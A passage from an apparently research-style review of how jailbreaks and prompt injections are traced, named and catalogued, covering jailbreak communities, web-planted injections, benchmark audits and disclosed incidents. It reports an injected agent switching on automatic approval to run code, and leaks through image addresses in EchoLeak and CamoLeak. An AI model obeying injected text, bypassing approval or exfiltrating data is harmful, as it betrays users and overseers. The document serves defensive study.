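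The method also cannot show that a prompt has two parents, because Louvain puts each prompt in a single community. Suppose someone joins two unrelated jailbreaks of equal length. If similarity is one minus the distance divided by the length of the longer text, the new prompt scores about 0.5 with each parent and may link to neither.

The record is also incomplete. Jailbreaks from one community, "Anarchy", took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because Discord users asked each other not to publish them. Anyone watching only Reddit would have dated the community almost five months too late. Posts also don't show how often people use each jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulates this from votes on JailbreakChat, a prompt-sharing site. Its simulated novices choose prompts in proportion to net votes, and its experienced users in proportion to how fast the votes are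 rising. This gives people testing detectors a realistic-looking mix of jailbreaks that changes daily, but the simulation assumes that people choose jailbreaks this way.

### Injections planted on websites

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections, which reduce to 363 templates. Of these, 54 account for 95% of the injections.

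This looks like copying on a large scale, but the search method probably exaggerates it. The search used 3,963 known phrases, so it would have missed injections in unusual words. Many of the templates are also so short, with just an order to ignore previous instructions and one simple task, that two people could easily write the same one independently.

A template's count is easier to interpret alongside the number of hosts (roughly, separate sites) it appears on. A template that asks for random numbers appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts, while one that asks for a story appears 1,463 times on just two, so the story template's count may reflect only one or two decisions by site owners. Owners placed about 81% of the injections found in the main web crawl. Many of the texts seem intended to protect a site's content or identify bots, so some of the apparent attackers are defending their own sites.

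### What malware analysts have learned

Malware analysts have grouped programs by descent for much longer. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) defines a malware family as a set of malicious files derived from common source code. Analysts can use the family to predict how a new file is likely to behave. However, an analyst needs about ten hours on average to examine an unfamiliar file fully, and malware authors disguise their code or steal other people's to mislead investigators. A program that includes stolen code descends from two sources, much like a composite jailbreak. Jailbreaks are easier for analysts to read than compiled programs, but they are also easier for attackers to rewrite.

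Family names have caused at least as much trouble. *MalDICT* (2023) describes a file labeled by nine antivirus products. Six identify the family correctly but use four different names for it: Andromeda, Androm, Gamarue and Wauchos. Of the other three, one gives only the general type of malware, one gives only a score, and one names the wrong family.

Tools such as the one described in *ClarAVy* (2025) translate the aliases and combine antivirus products' answers. *AndroTruth* (2025) warns that such tools may pass on an error that several products share. Joyce and colleagues measured the accuracy of combined labels on 3,095 files that experts had assigned to families in published reports. A majority vote among antivirus products gave the right family for 62% of the files, and AVClass, a popular labelling tool, did so for 47%.

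A list of aliases cannot resolve every disagreement, because some labeling systems also group the files differently. *Beyond Labeling* (2019) compares two sets of labels for the same 1,196 files and finds only three family names in common. On average, files from one family in the first set had 4.2 different labels in the second, and files with one label in the second set came from 1.5 families in the first. Some of the extra labels may be subfamilies.

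Joyce and colleagues found the line between an alias and a variant "often nebulous", so they treated a new name as an alias if somebody had renamed the program without adding functions. They treated the program as a variant if it had gained significant functions and later reports used a new name.

### What lineage is good for

The most immediate use of lineage is to remove duplicates. When Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections, 48.8% of the 868,374 records were exact copies of others. Of the 544 templates in SEP, a benchmark that tests whether models separate instructions from data, 542 also occur in the TaskTracker dataset. A team that trained a detector on TaskTracker and tested it on SEP would be reusing almost all the test templates from training, and might mistake the result for success on new attacks. Exact matching misses copies that differ by even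 a comma, so a measure like Levenshtein distance would probably find more.

Lineage also helps investigators follow the people behind attacks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. One Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, and soon adapted the prompts to newer models. Jailbreaks reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a developer who monitors those two platforms can gain some time to respond.

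But a jailbreak's family does not reliably predict whether a defence will stop it. Against the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, the most effective jailbreaks had a success rate of 48%. The rate rose to 78% when Shen and colleagues changed 5% of the words, and to 86% when they changed 10%. Edits this small would usually leave a prompt in the same community. Lineage predicted Prompt Guard's results only because the copies had kept the wording it detects, and an attacker who knows this can change the wording.

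A third use is recognising reinvented attacks. Iyer and colleagues examined 76 doubtful claims that an attack was new and corrected 33 of them. Five concerned attacks that someone else had already published, without credit in the later paper. Most of the others were general categories or duplicates from the same paper. The number of rediscoveries is probably higher, because the check covered only claims that looked suspicious or conflicted with another paper.

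Machine paraphrasing makes an attack's descent harder to trace, but a program that generates attacks can also make tracing easier by logging each change. *RedDarwin* (2026) analyses 65 attack procedures that have complete version histories, with 899 recorded revisions.

### One attack with 29 names

Research papers have a naming problem much like the one in malware. Iyer and colleagues compiled 2,521 groups of attacks from 6,366 mentions in 932 papers. The GCG algorithm appeared under 29 names in 376 of the papers, and another method, AutoDAN, under 11 names in 259. Some of these names are probably just abbreviations or spelling variants, but merging them still took more than fifty hand-made lists of variants, with rules to prevent mistakes such as folding GCG into the general term "gradient-based".

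Other categories have the opposite problem and hold too many attacks. Sixty leaves of the tree are catch-alls that each contain at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest, for altered images, contains 126. GCG has both problems. The leaf named after it holds 67 attacks, which Iyer and colleagues suggest dividing into four groups.

They also estimate that about 18% of the attacks reported in each period are new, and take this as a sign that the field is still growing while it matures. The table gives their counts, except for the first half of 2023, which has only three papers. The last column shows the number of new attacks per paper.

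| Period | Papers | Mentions of attacks | Mentions of new attacks | Share new | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
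| January–June 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The 18% is a share of mentions, and every paper that discusses GCG adds another mention of an old attack. If papers start reviewing more earlier work, the share falls even if researchers invent new attacks at the same rate. When each distinct attack is counted once, 1,133 of the 2,521 groups (45%) still counted as new after the checks. Neither figure measures how often a taxonomy needs a new category, because a new attack can fit an existing one. The GCG leaf alone contains 27 attacks that counted as new.

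A register of names would fix part of this. For each attack, it could keep a reference example and a list of synonyms, as biologists do for species, and add a permanent number and the source that first described the attack. A researcher could then find all 376 papers on GCG in one search, and a reviewer could check more easily whether an attack was new. Iyer and colleagues have released their identifiers and merging code, which would be a reasonable start.

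Experience with malware suggests that the register's editors should not settle names by majority vote. They would also need a rule for variants, such as giving an attack its own number when its author adds a technique and recording a synonym when only the name differs. They would have to split entries as well as merge them, because in 16 of the doubtful cases that Iyer and colleagues reviewed, different methods had been grouped together. A register would leave the catch-all categories as they are, because correct names don't show how to divide 67 related attacks.

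### Two audits of the benchmarks

Audits of benchmark coverage depend more on categories than on names. Iyer and colleagues placed three benchmarks in their grid of four targets and six defences. HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, covers four of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test injections against agents, cover two others. Together they cover at most six cells, or 25%, and three more jailbreak benchmarks covered no additional cells.

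Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks have "zero overlapping cells", but InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells. HarmBench shares no cells with either.

Damianakis and Psounis did a similar audit with the six classes of PIAtlas. They counted a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates belonged to it. The table shows the results for four agent benchmarks.

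| Benchmark | Labelled templates | PIAtlas classes covered | Cells covered in the Iyer grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 2 | Not audited |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 2 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 4 | The same 2 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 4 | Not audited |

All four use instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. AgentDojo and AgentDyn also use social engineering and obfuscation, but only three templates in AgentDojo and one in AgentDyn use obfuscation. None of the four uses scenario framing, such as a persona.

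The two audits differ on whether AgentDojo adds anything to InjecAgent. In the grid, the two benchmarks look interchangeable because both test hijacking and data theft through injected text. In PIAtlas, AgentDojo covers two more classes. A defence could pass InjecAgent and fail AgentDojo because it cannot handle a message written to look as if it came from the user, and the grid would not show this.

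### Attackers who could test the defence

Benchmark authors usually write their attacks in advance, but entrants in the LLMail-Inject competition could change their approach when a defence stopped them. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,000 templates from the competition with 4,663 from benchmarks. Because ASB's five wrappers supply so many of the benchmark templates, the table also gives shares that exclude ASB, calculated from the published figures. The last column corrects the competition shares for labelling errors, using a sample that one of the researchers labelled by hand.

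| Class | All benchmarks | Benchmarks without ASB | Competition | Competition, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% | 63% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% | 59% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% | 13% |

The differences in spoofing and obfuscation are too large for labelling errors or ASB to explain. The difference in social engineering is much less certain, since leaving out ASB reduces it from 37 percentage points to about 15.

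All of this comes from one competition with one kind of application. The defences included classifiers that screened the text, which gave people a strong reason to disguise it. Damianakis and Psounis also combined results from different scenarios and levels of defence, so the comparison doesn't show whether people changed tactics as the defences became stronger. Researchers could test this by comparing what the same participants sent against weak and strong defences.

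The competition templates are also not independent of each other. Damianakis and Psounis kept them separate from the benchmarks because so many were near-duplicates, and a few persistent teams reusing one fake tag could raise the share of spoofing considerably. Grouping the submissions by descent before counting would show how much this matters. The shares don't show which techniques worked either, since only about 1.4% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. The results are still a good reason to add disguised and spoofed attacks to benchmarks, because people who could see a defence evidently thought these techniques worth trying.

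### Thirteen disclosed incidents

Damianakis and Psounis mapped thirteen attacks on real products, disclosed between 2024 and 2026. All thirteen used instruction manipulation and five used structural spoofing, but only one used obfuscation (or two, counting a documented variant). In this respect the attacks resemble the benchmarks more than the competition. However, security researchers reported all thirteen, and a researcher demonstrating a flaw does not need to disguise the text once a plain instruction works.

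Attackers put much of their ingenuity into getting the text to the model and getting data out. PIAtlas records both steps separately from its classes. The table describes four of the incidents.

| Incident | PIAtlas classes | How the text reached the model | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Instruction manipulation, structural spoofing | A post in a public channel | A link carried data out |
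| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot), 2025 | Instruction manipulation, social engineering | An email that the assistant retrieved automatically | An image address on an approved site carried data out |
| "YOLO mode" (GitHub Copilot), 2025 | Instruction manipulation | A comment in source code | The agent turned on automatic approval, which let it run code |
| CamoLeak (GitHub Copilot Chat), 2025 | Instruction manipulation, output coercion | A hidden comment on a proposed code change | A series of image addresses leaked data one character at a time |

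The classes for EchoLeak would lead a defender to train the model to resist persuasion and rank instructions better. Both might help, but blocking automatic image loading would have closed the route by which the data left, whatever the email said. The Iyer grid at least records that the text came from an untrusted source, but it has no place for that route.

Experiments on web pages also show that an injection's success depends on how the application delivers it to the model. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages that contained injections. When the application reduced a page to plain text, some of the smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time. When it kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. About 70% of the injections on the web are in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata, so whether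 they reach the model depends on how the application prepares the page.

A catalogue of incidents should therefore record how the text arrived, what the application was allowed to do, and how data could leave. Bishop's method of listing the conditions an attack needs would cover all three.

### Coverage of a doubtful grid

A grid's coverage percentage depends on how its designers divided the rows and columns. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also write that splitting rows or columns can only lower the percentage. Two changes to their grid show that this claim is wrong.

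| Grid | Cells | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Service disruption split into three kinds | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Safety bypass split into two kinds of harm | 30 | 10 | 33% |

The last row assumes that HarmBench tests both kinds of harm with each of its four groups of techniques. Coverage ranges from 17% to 33% even though the tests are the same. Counting leaves instead of cells gives about 80%, because researchers have written most about the attacks that benchmarks already test. Iyer and colleagues reject that figure, arguing that the amount of research on an attack doesn't measure its danger. Counting cells, however, implicitly assumes that every cell matters equally.

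The specific gaps are more reliable than the percentages. None of the six audited benchmarks tests service disruption, however one draws the grid. Published attacks have made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. The benchmarks grade the content of an answer, so they would miss such an attack even if the test set included it. A benchmark team can address this gap by measuring cost and delay, whether or not "service disruption" is a valid category.

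Validity matters much more for the cells that count as covered. Marking a cell as covered implies that results for the attacks tested there are evidence about the rest of the cell. HarmBench fills the cell for obfuscated jailbreaks with GCG and other automatic searches, none of which simply encodes or translates a request. Chu and colleagues showed that a perplexity filter can stop most GCG attacks but no Base64 requests. A developer could therefore test that filter in a "covered" cell, get a good result, and remain completely exposed to another attack in the same cell.

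An auditor can reduce this risk by listing the attacks tested in each cell and checking whether results for some predict results for the others. If they don't, the cell needs to be split before anyone counts it as covered.
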